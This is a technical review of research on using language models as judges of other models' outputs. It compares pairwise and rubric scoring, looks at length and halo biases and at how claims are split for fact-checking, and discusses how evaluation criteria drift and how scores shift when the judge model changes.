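| Judge | Win rate, comparison | Win rate, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

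Several AI judges recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did, but this does not make them closer to expert opinion, because that order came from a prompt. A more direct test compares the AI judges' rankings of the three levels with the lawyers' rankings. For GPT-5.4, the mean rank correlation with the lawyers was 0.375 when both used comparisons and 0.200 when both used rubrics. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.611 and 0.242. Comparison brought these two judges closer to the lawyers. However, the lawyers' own rubric rankings were so unstable that the rubric figures would probably be low even for a judge that marked exactly as lawyers do.

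The rubrics' deductions for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material also made GPT-5.4's rubric scoring worse. Across the three levels from intermediate to excellent answers, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the excellent answers had the lowest net score. Its average rubric scores put 37% of the pairs of levels in the intended order with the deductions and 71% without them, the same share as its comparisons. For this judge, the choice between rubric and comparison mattered less than whether the rubric had penalties.

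The penalties may still have been correct. An answer that says more has more room for mistakes, and GPT-5.4 may have found real ones that a quick comparison would miss.

### Length, seniority and other doubts

The longer answer also came from the higher level in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have beaten every judge in the table.

To measure the effect, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answer so that it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple model divides the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

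before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57% of the time. Rubric scoring gave a similar 54.2%, but that figure comes from a different set of judgments and isn't corrected for length. The estimate is imprecise, and a longer legal memo may deserve to win because it covers more. The follow-up did not include AI judges, so we don't know how much of Claude Opus 4.8's 89% reflects a preference for longer answers.

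The results by seniority also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. If comparison works because it lets experts use knowledge they cannot put into words, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience matched the intended order in 74.3% of comparisons, and those with 20 years or more in only 55.7%. Comparison improved on the rubric by 19 points in the less experienced group and by 5 in the senior group. The senior group had only seven members, but the pattern fits Thurstone's simpler claim that comparing is easier than scoring. Senior lawyers may also have a different idea of excellent work from the one in the prompt.

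The experiment changed two things at once. The lawyers who compared answers had no rubric, and those who scored answers had one. Nobody compared pairs with the rubric or gave a single overall score without it, so the results cannot show whether comparing pairs improved the judgments or using the rubric made them worse. Comparing pairs with a rubric is practical. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, has AI judges choose between two items using fixed criteria that the user defined.

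The quality levels may also have favoured judging by overall impression, because all six qualities rose and fell together. Real work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-5.4 judge answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. Its win rate was 58% with comparisons and 45% with rubrics, so comparisons kept their advantage, at least for that judge and for answers written to specification.

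### Evidence in favour of specific rubrics

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, came to a more favourable view of rubrics with medical questions from HealthBench. Judges from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to each question separately, and the researchers counted how often the good one scored higher. The judges worked under four conditions:

- no rubric, with one overall score;
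- five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness;
- 37 narrower criteria shared among many questions;
- the criteria that physicians had written for that particular question.

Judges were consistently most accurate with question-specific criteria, and they were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Broader criteria led to many ties because the judges often decided that both answers met them. Every judge scored one answer at a time, so pairwise comparison cannot explain these differences. The three conditions with a rubric also used the same procedure, so comparing them is a fairly well-controlled test of how specific the criteria should be.

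The way the bad answers were written, however, gave specific rubrics an advantage. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a Qwen model wrote the bad ones by following criteria taken from unrelated questions. If a parent asked about a child's rash and the model followed criteria for a question about blood pressure, the answer could look accurate and well written by general standards but fail almost every criterion about rashes.

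The conflict with *JudgmentBench* is therefore smaller than it appears. Dhole and Agichtein's bad answers probably lacked content that the question required, which a specific rubric is good at detecting. The legal answers in *JudgmentBench* came from one model working on the right task and differed mainly in thoroughness. Rubrics made largely of yes-or-no content checks would detect missing content well but would be bad at judging thoroughness.

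### How far experts agree with each other

Both studies measure how close a judge comes to expert opinion, but experts often disagree with each other. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

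Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that reflects stable differences between the essays. If the errors of different markers are independent, the reliability of an average of k markers is

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one marker. With r = 0.58, three professors reach 0.81 and 17 reach 0.96, as the study found. In the standard theory of testing, even a perfect judge's correlation with a set of grades cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. That limit is 0.76 against one professor and 0.98 against the average of 17. The same judge can therefore look mediocre in one study and excellent in another, so a figure for agreement with experts means little unless it comes with the number of experts and how well they agreed with each other.

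Averaging helps when disagreement is noise, but sometimes experts interpret the rules differently. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a case in a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, using the same official grading regulation and model answers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends kappa to several judges and numerical scores. Alpha is interpreted like kappa, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

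The examiners' agreement (alpha) was only 0.36. It was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, the same as for the three AI judges that the researchers studied most closely, but −0.34 on the five answers to the remaining question. Three of those five candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that the model answer treated as decisive. The regulation gives 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but does not specify which range applies when that citation is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

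No AI judge consistently took the strict view. Across these three answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged at least 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5. On one answer the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, and the three closely studied AI judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Those three judges look very accurate when compared with the average, but no examiner gave the answer a middling mark.

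A developer who chooses the judge closest to the average will reject any judge that applies the strict reading, even though the regulation allows it. More capable judges would not solve this, because the regulation does not specify the answer. The Bar Council could resolve it by stating how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. The study is small, and its 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, but the marks on those three answers are too far apart to be ordinary noise.

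The study also found that the AI judges agreed less with one another when written guidance was removed. Agreement among the three closely studied judges, measured by alpha, fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation, which sets the rules for awarding marks. It fell to 0.47 without the model answer, so in this exam the model answer did more than the regulation to align the judges.

### When each approach has the advantage

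Comparison is better for ranking several competent answers when quality is hard to break down into criteria and nobody needs reasons for the ranking. A rubric is better when a single answer must meet a standard, or when someone has to know what was wrong with it. How close a rubric brings the judge to expert opinion depends on the task and on who wrote the criteria.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture under three rubrics. For task quality, the most objective of the three, the average correlation between an AI judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. For the two subjective rubrics, the corresponding percentages were 58% and 66%. Since the answers, judges and people were the same throughout, the differences come from the criteria.

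A criterion with a definite answer helps only if the judge knows enough to find that answer. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o, the criteria that human raters had used. The models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and assistant replies, about 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. Stronger models have probably narrowed this gap, but a judge still needs medical knowledge to apply a rubric that asks whether a summary is medically accurate.

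Criteria written by models can resemble human criteria but still produce scores that agree poorly with scores from expert criteria. Siro and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's criteria corresponded to human ones. Dhole and Agichtein had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, write rubrics for HealthBench questions without showing it any examples, and used the rubrics to score the physicians' answers. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' own rubrics. The correlation rose to 0.55 when they first showed Qwen3-14B rubrics for similar questions.

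Dhole and Agichtein describe the rubrics written without examples as generic, but the one they print has a worse fault in its weights. The question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covers specific emergencies, such as what to do if the umbilical cord slips out first. The model's rubric has ten criteria, and the five with negative weights all describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency", so a judge that applied them literally would subtract points for each one the answer met. The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an ideal answer would score zero, which anyone who tried the rubric on one good answer would notice. This kind of error may explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under the rubrics written without examples and 0.37 under the physicians' own.

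Models can also make a rubric clearer without making it more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges apply rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and dialogue. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite the clauses the judges disagreed on most, without showing it any human ratings. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On the other two tasks, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Rewriting a vague clause commits every judge to one reading of it, and a model that has not seen the experts' ratings can only guess which reading they would choose.

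## Should a judge score criteria one at a time or all together?

Scoring criteria "all together" can mean asking the judge for one overall verdict or for a separate verdict on each criterion in a single reply.

### The halo effect

The main argument for separate scoring comes from the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 study of army officers' ratings. He found that scores for different qualities were too closely correlated. For one rater of 137 aviation cadets, *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but it is hard to see why they would also have much better physiques. Thorndike attributed this to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every score. The factor collapse that Feuer and colleagues found may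 partly be a halo effect too.

One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge has no earlier score to match. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* on Brazilian exam essays, which judges score on five competencies. Because a good writer may score well on several competencies, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the competency's difficulty and the judge's severity, then measured the correlation between the parts of the scores that the model didn't explain. For six low-priced judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when they gave all five scores in one reply and 0.16 when each score had its own request, with five of the six judges showing a decrease.

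Some halo remained, perhaps because a judge still reads the whole essay each time and can form the same impression of it. Trained human raters also show halo. On one set of English essays, the median AI judge had a halo of 0.19 by this measure, while two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judge had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had found more halo in judges than in humans, but it used different essays for each. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unsettled because the results depend heavily on how the model is fitted.

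### Do separate requests give better verdicts?

Reducing halo is useful only if the scores also become more accurate. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both models from 2024. They measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

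with a correction for ties. A value of 1 means that judge and humans put every pair of outputs in the same order, and 0 means no relation between their orders.

The essays came from three school writing tasks with 13 criteria in total, which gives 26 comparisons for the two judges. Separate requests brought the judge significantly closer to the human scores in 17 comparisons, and a single request did so in 4. The differences were small, at most 0.06 in tau.

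The effect was much larger for instruction following, where each criterion is a yes-or-no question about one part of an instruction. Asking each question in a separate request raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. When the judges answered all the questions in one reply, they were strongly biased towards "yes".

Huynh and colleagues also suspected that a criterion's position in the list affected agreement. On two essay tasks, when the judges scored all the criteria in a single reply, agreement fell from the first criterion to the third and then partly recovered. But the third criterion, language, also had the lowest agreement when the judges scored it alone, so it is probably just harder to judge.

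The choice of format matters less for newer judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash make the same 5,003 judgments one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. The judgments covered nine human-labeled datasets, including chemistry answers, medical advice, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Only four of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets) showed a statistically clear difference. Reading the whole rubric at once raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on learners' essays by about 6 points, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long explanatory answers and Gemini's by 4.5 on assistant replies. In 16 other comparisons, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

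Milder marking may explain part of the gain on essays. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human labels with separate requests and 1.05 below with the whole rubric. With the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

Formats with similar average accuracy can also give different verdicts on many criteria. Luna's verdict changed on 24% of criteria when the format changed. Some of these changes are noise, since repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 14% of verdicts. In that sample, switching formats changed more verdicts than repeating the request did, by about 9.5 percentage points. The two formats ran eight days apart, so a model update may have contributed to the difference. Still, someone disputing a single verdict has reason to ask which format the judge used.

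Scoring criteria in separate requests multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 but the cost by only about 1.8 for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 for DeepSeek. Most of the cost is for the judge's reasoning and explanations, which it has to produce for every criterion in either format. Luna's and DeepSeek's providers also charged less for the instructions that every request repeats.

### Errors that neither format removes

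Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both take a whole rubric in one request. The three language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Yet in either format, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language-model judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

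Despite their different designs, the judges mostly failed in the same places. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that used graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts when they scored criteria separately and 96.8% when they read the whole rubric. If the errors were independent, the share would have been about 50%. For the Decider's confident errors, the shares were 86.5% and 88.1%.

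Scoring each criterion in a separate request can stop one verdict from influencing another, but it cannot correct a misreading that all the judges share. Some of these errors may not be misreadings. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of them. That disagreement may help explain why the overlap is so much higher than the 16% to 21% that Peng and colleagues found among judges checking criteria with definite answers, although the two studies also measured overlap differently.

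Separate requests have a practical advantage when a cheap judge marks everything first and passes only doubtful criteria to a more expensive one. On one set of chat replies, matching Gemini's accuracy meant sending 38% of the criteria to the second judge. Those criteria came from 82% of the replies, so a second judge that reads whole rubrics would have had to mark most of the replies again. With separate requests and Jev as the cheap judge, this arrangement matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets, but on only four with whole rubrics. It improved accuracy only slightly. With second judges in the same price class, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

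### What a list of parts can miss

The main argument against scoring criteria one at a time is that a list of criteria can leave out something that matters to overall quality. According to the official guide for one of the essay tasks that Huynh and colleagues used, a list of features "cannot perfectly describe every response", and markers should score their overall impression from a single reading.

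This problem gets worse when the judge makes its list from the answer it is marking. A common way to check facts is to split an answer into single claims and verify each one. This can expose a false claim but not a missing fact, because the list includes only what the answer says.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured the effect. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A correct answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partially supported. Each judge did all its work in one request, under one of four designs:

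- split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference;
- judge the candidate as a whole, with a short rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style;
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each;
- split both.

One question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the 1923 date.

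A judge that splits the candidate into claims has only one to check. That claim matches the reference, and Claude Opus 4.6 returned "supported". A judge that splits the reference has two claims to check and finds no match for the date of the arch, so Opus returned "partially supported". With the holistic rubric, Opus also noticed the missing date and returned "partially supported", though it called the date supplementary. A judge that splits both texts finds that the candidate's claim matches the reference but one of the reference's claims is missing from the candidate, and must decide which finding should determine the label.

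The bridge question comes from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that need more than one answer. For each of 200 questions, Zhang used the reference as the complete answer and made an incomplete answer from the first half of the dataset's short answers to that question. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Judge | Split the candidate | Holistic rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
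|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than the holistic rubric, which scored 7.25 to 15.5 points higher than splitting the candidate. Almost all of the difference came from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them when it split the candidate, 47% with the holistic rubric and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic rubric, and splitting the candidate also used more.

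On 200 QAMPARI questions, which have lists as answers, the holistic rubric again beat splitting the candidate answer, by 1.75 to 7 points. The holistic rubric was already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting the reference answer could hardly improve on it.

The order changed on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were popular misconceptions. Splitting the candidate beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was statistically clear for two of the four judges. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference says it depends on the country, and the candidate says the right side. Opus called this "unsupported" when it split the candidate but "partially supported" with the holistic rubric. When the only claim on the list is false, little else can earn partial credit.

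On ASQA, the holistic prompt mentioned completeness, but the main prompt for splitting the candidate answer did not. To check whether this made the comparison unfair, Zhang tested 50 ASQA answers with a new splitting prompt that asked for completeness. Opus's accuracy stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. Telling the judge to look for omissions did not help when its list contained only what was in the answer.

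### Incomplete by whose standard?

Someone who asks when construction started on a bridge may want only one date. Zhang's constructed labels mark an answer with only that date as incomplete because the reference contains more, whether or not the question called for it.

To test a looser standard, Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine. All nine were ASQA answers that Zhang considered correct but not exhaustive. For example, one question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The candidate answer gave that date but not when the amendment was passed, so it was marked down under the constructed labels. The table shows how many of the 60 answers each judge labelled correctly under each standard.

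| Judge | Labels | Split the candidate | Holistic rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Zhang's own | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang's own | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Zhang's own | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The ranking of the designs reversed for all three judges under the looser standard. A judge that is good at finding omissions loses points when omissions no longer count as faults. Splitting the candidate beat the holistic rubric by only one or two answers under this standard, and the sample is too small to show that it is better. The labels also come from one person, who may have seen the judges' verdicts.

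The constructed answers also don't test whether a judge catches a false claim added to a complete answer, because every complete answer was an exact copy of the reference. The prompt for splitting the reference does not include a check for extra claims, so an answer that gave both dates for the bridge but named the wrong architect might pass.

Zhang also tried 100 answers that Claude models had written freely. Judges that split the reference accepted 19% to 36% of the full answers as complete. Nobody had checked these answers against the reference, so some probably were incomplete. The shortened versions were no more reliable, since 25 of the 100 matched the full answer except for an extra full stop.

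### Turning separate scores into an overall verdict

Even accurate scores on each criterion can give a poor overall verdict if the rule for combining them is wrong. Huynh and colleagues compared people's overall ratings with GPT-4o's own overall ratings and with its separate criterion scores combined by a rule. The figures below are values of tau.

| Material | One overall rating | Separate scores, combined |
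|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.437 | 0.279 |
| Responses to a passage, general rubric | 0.695 | 0.669 |
| Responses to a passage, task-specific rubric | 0.629 | 0.585 |
| Instruction following | 0.536 | 0.474 |

The overall rating was closer to people's ratings in all four cases. For Llama, it was closer in three, but the combined scores were slightly closer on responses to a passage with a general rubric (0.710 versus 0.700).

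The rule for essays was Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Suppose one essay scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 on the five criteria for persuasive writing, and another scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. An average would clearly favour the first essay, but under Pareto dominance neither wins, because the second scores higher on the last criterion.

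That criterion is "conventions", which includes spelling and grammar. The people who gave persuasive essays their overall ratings were told to ignore such errors, so a criterion that should not have counted could block a verdict. The judge's scores were also probability-weighted averages, not whole numbers, so a difference of 0.01 could block one too. Huynh and colleagues chose the rule to avoid inventing weights, and they describe the resulting agreement as a lower bound.

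For instruction following, the score was the share of questions answered "yes", which gives every question equal weight. Suppose a user asks for an apology to a customer, in French and under 100 words. A 110-word apology in French and a 90-word apology in English each meet two of the three requirements, but the customer may be unable to read the English one. Different weights would help, though they might also give a model in training an easier way to raise its score.

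The complexity of the rubric may also matter. Huynh and colleagues also compared each of GPT-4o's separate scores with people's scores on the same criterion. For persuasive essays, which had the most complicated overall rubric, agreement was higher on four of the five criteria than on the overall rating. For the two essay tasks with simpler overall rubrics, agreement was usually higher on the overall rating. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, and agreement on word choice isn't directly comparable to agreement on the quality of the whole essay.

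Examples often made more difference than the format. When the researchers added three graded essays and some background to the separate requests, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all 13 essay criteria, including word choice, where tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama benefited less consistently, and its agreement fell significantly on three of the five criteria for persuasive essays.

Scoring criteria separately can also give the best results when the criteria suit the task. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had judges grade search results separately on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, then combined the grades into one relevance label. In a 2024 competition, this method had a rank correlation of 0.99, the highest of any entry. Because coverage was one of the criteria, the judges had to look for missing information, which a list of the text's own claims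 would not have prompted them to do. Their labels were more generous than people's, but equally generous for every search system, so this hardly affected how the systems ranked.

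## Can criteria be fixed before anyone has read the outputs?

Evaluators are often advised, as teachers are, to write criteria before looking at any outputs, so that the outputs cannot influence the standard. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers try to set criteria for a model's work and saw them change those criteria as they graded. The researchers named this criteria drift and concluded that nobody can settle criteria completely in advance.

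### How EvalGen works

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers create automatic checks on a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as a limit on length. The developer edits the list and chooses whether ordinary code or an AI judge should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one while the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, the tool keeps the candidate that agrees best with the developer's grades, and a report card shows how well the chosen checks match those grades. Developers can also start by grading at least five outputs before they see any criteria.

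The measure of agreement combines two rates. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake:

alignment = 2·C·(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

In a test on GPT-3.5's descriptions of 100 Amazon products, four EvalGen checks rejected 73% of the bad descriptions and 39% of the good ones, for an alignment score of 0.66. SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input, used nine checks and rejected only 49% of the bad descriptions, while also rejecting 39% of the good ones. On information extracted from 84 medical calls, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, but they performed equally well, and each passed two-thirds of the bad outputs.

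### What the nine developers did

The researchers recruited nine people through Twitter, all of whom had built software on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to work with a GPT-3.5 prompt for picking out up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describing each in a sentence, leaving out hashtags. Seven started with criteria, mostly ones GPT-4 had suggested, and the other two graded some outputs first.

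As they graded, participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. Two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

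Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades, which gave the tool grades that the participant did not believe.

Participants rated how well the finished checks matched their grades on a seven-point scale. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Some of the mismatch came from standards that nobody had written down. For example, two participants with a criterion against hashtags received the same code, which looked for the # character. It worked for the one who wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but not for the one who wanted Nike left out altogether.

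### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument has three premises:

1. People need criteria in order to grade outputs.
2. Grading outputs changes their criteria.
3. Some of those changes depend on what the particular outputs contain.

Therefore, people cannot completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs.

People need some standard to grade outputs, but it doesn't have to be written down. Marking an output good or bad requires only an overall verdict, so someone can start with a rough idea, grade a few outputs and write the criteria afterwards. Shankar and colleagues' description of the situation as a catch-22 therefore overstates the difficulty.

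The researchers directly observed that grading changed people's criteria, though in few people and in a setting that probably encouraged change. Most participants worked on a prompt they had not written and started from a list of criteria that GPT-4 had proposed. Some of the apparent drift may have come from people replacing GPT-4's criteria with their own, or thinking about the task for the first time. A careful author might also have noticed the problem with hashtags without reading any outputs, since the prompt mentions them.

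The strongest reason to think that criteria cannot be fixed in advance is that they depend on particular outputs, and someone writing criteria cannot list every fault that a model has yet to produce. But this shows only that a list written in advance is likely to be incomplete, and such a list may still contain most of what matters.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled even if people had graded for an hour or two, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. They compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep testing the law. This is a good reason to expect criteria to change when the outputs change, but they could still settle for the outputs of one model. Forty minutes was too short to test this, but a longer study could count the new and altered criteria in each successive batch of outputs. If the count fell almost to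 zero and rose again with a new model, criteria would be stable for one system but not across systems.

### Learning from the outputs or overfitting to them

Revising criteria after reading outputs does not always improve them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the criteria people write before reading outputs from those they write afterwards. Their participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. For each of three tasks, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes reading three models' outputs and adding or revising criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

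The experts put much of their professional knowledge into criteria they wrote before seeing any output. One dietitian required cereals to have at least 10% of the recommended daily fibre. The experts focused more on presentation after reading the outputs. The dietitians wrote no criteria in advance about whether an answer was understandable, but they wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

Some criteria added after reading the outputs addressed faults in them. When an output recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other added criteria only described what an output had already done. After reading an output that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. The language models added this kind of criterion most often.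 One required an algebra hint to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, as the outputs had done.

When a model copies features of the outputs into its criteria in this way, it can end up requiring something an expert considers a fault. After reading the same outputs, a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while one model's criteria required an explanation of how refined grains relate to it. In another case, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criteria required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

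Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they observed genuine drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting known examples so closely that the result fails on new ones. Their data cannot settle this, because nobody applied the criteria to new outputs. Some additions may also have come from extra time alone, since no group wrote a second list without seeing outputs. A better test would have other experts rank new outputs without a rubric. If the revised criteria predicted that ranking better than the original ones did, the people who revised them had learned something general.

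One recommendation is for experts to write criteria from the task alone first, then return later, if the budget allows, to look for errors and omissions. Language models would contribute only before any outputs exist. Nobody has tested this workflow in practice, but it would at least preserve a record of what the experts wanted before a model's answers influenced them.

### Why a longer list may not help

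A rubric can also be inadequate when the marker's standards have not changed. Sadler (2009) argues this about essays and other complex student work in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists. Any rubric short enough to use is therefore a sample of the possible criteria, and some essays will have an important merit or fault that it leaves out.

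If a marker notices a relevant quality that the criteria don't list, ignoring it gives the wrong grade, and counting it breaks the promise to students that only the listed criteria matter. Some markers adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total agrees with their overall judgment. The completed rubric then looks like the basis of a decision the marker had already made.

Adding criteria does not fully solve the problem. Sadler argues that some qualities resist description, and that criteria which look distinct on paper overlap when a marker applies them. Under his demanding test, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a mediocre one that does well on all of them. The legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench* would probably fail this test, because excellent and intermediate answers usually received the same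 number of points.

Sadler's evidence comes from earlier research and conversations with academics, so it does not show how often these problems change a grade. Sadler also accepts that the weaknesses of preset criteria do not by themselves justify holistic grading, which suffers from halo effects, bias and the influence of the previous essay the marker read.

### Three reasons an old score may no longer apply

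An evaluation can go out of date because people change their standards, because outputs reveal a fault nobody foresaw, or because a new judge model applies the same written criteria differently.

| What changed | Example | Consequence for old scores |
|---|---|---|
| People's standards | "All entities must be proper nouns" becomes "most" | They reflect a standard the grader no longer holds |
| The known faults | An answer recommends a harmful diet that no criterion mentions | They may be right about the listed criteria but miss the fault |
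| The judge model | The company keeps the rubric and installs a new version of the judge | They may not be on the same scale as new scores |

Regrading an old output can help identify the cause. If a person now gives it a different grade, their standards may have changed or they may be inconsistent, so it helps to ask them why. If the person's grade stays the same but the judge's score changes, the judge is the more likely cause. Rewriting the criteria because of a change in the judge would be a mistake, since the person's standards haven't changed.

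### The same rubric with a new judge

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and replaced the judge. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 61.7% with the 4-billion-parameter one. On three datasets of paired answers, including LLMBar, successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically clear. A larger judge was not always better. On PandaLM, a set of everyday comparisons, Qwen3 scored 77.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 76.9% with 32 billion.

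Two versions of a judge can be similarly accurate but give different verdicts, as can happen when the format changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) looked for such differences by having old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt.

| Replacement | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
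|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
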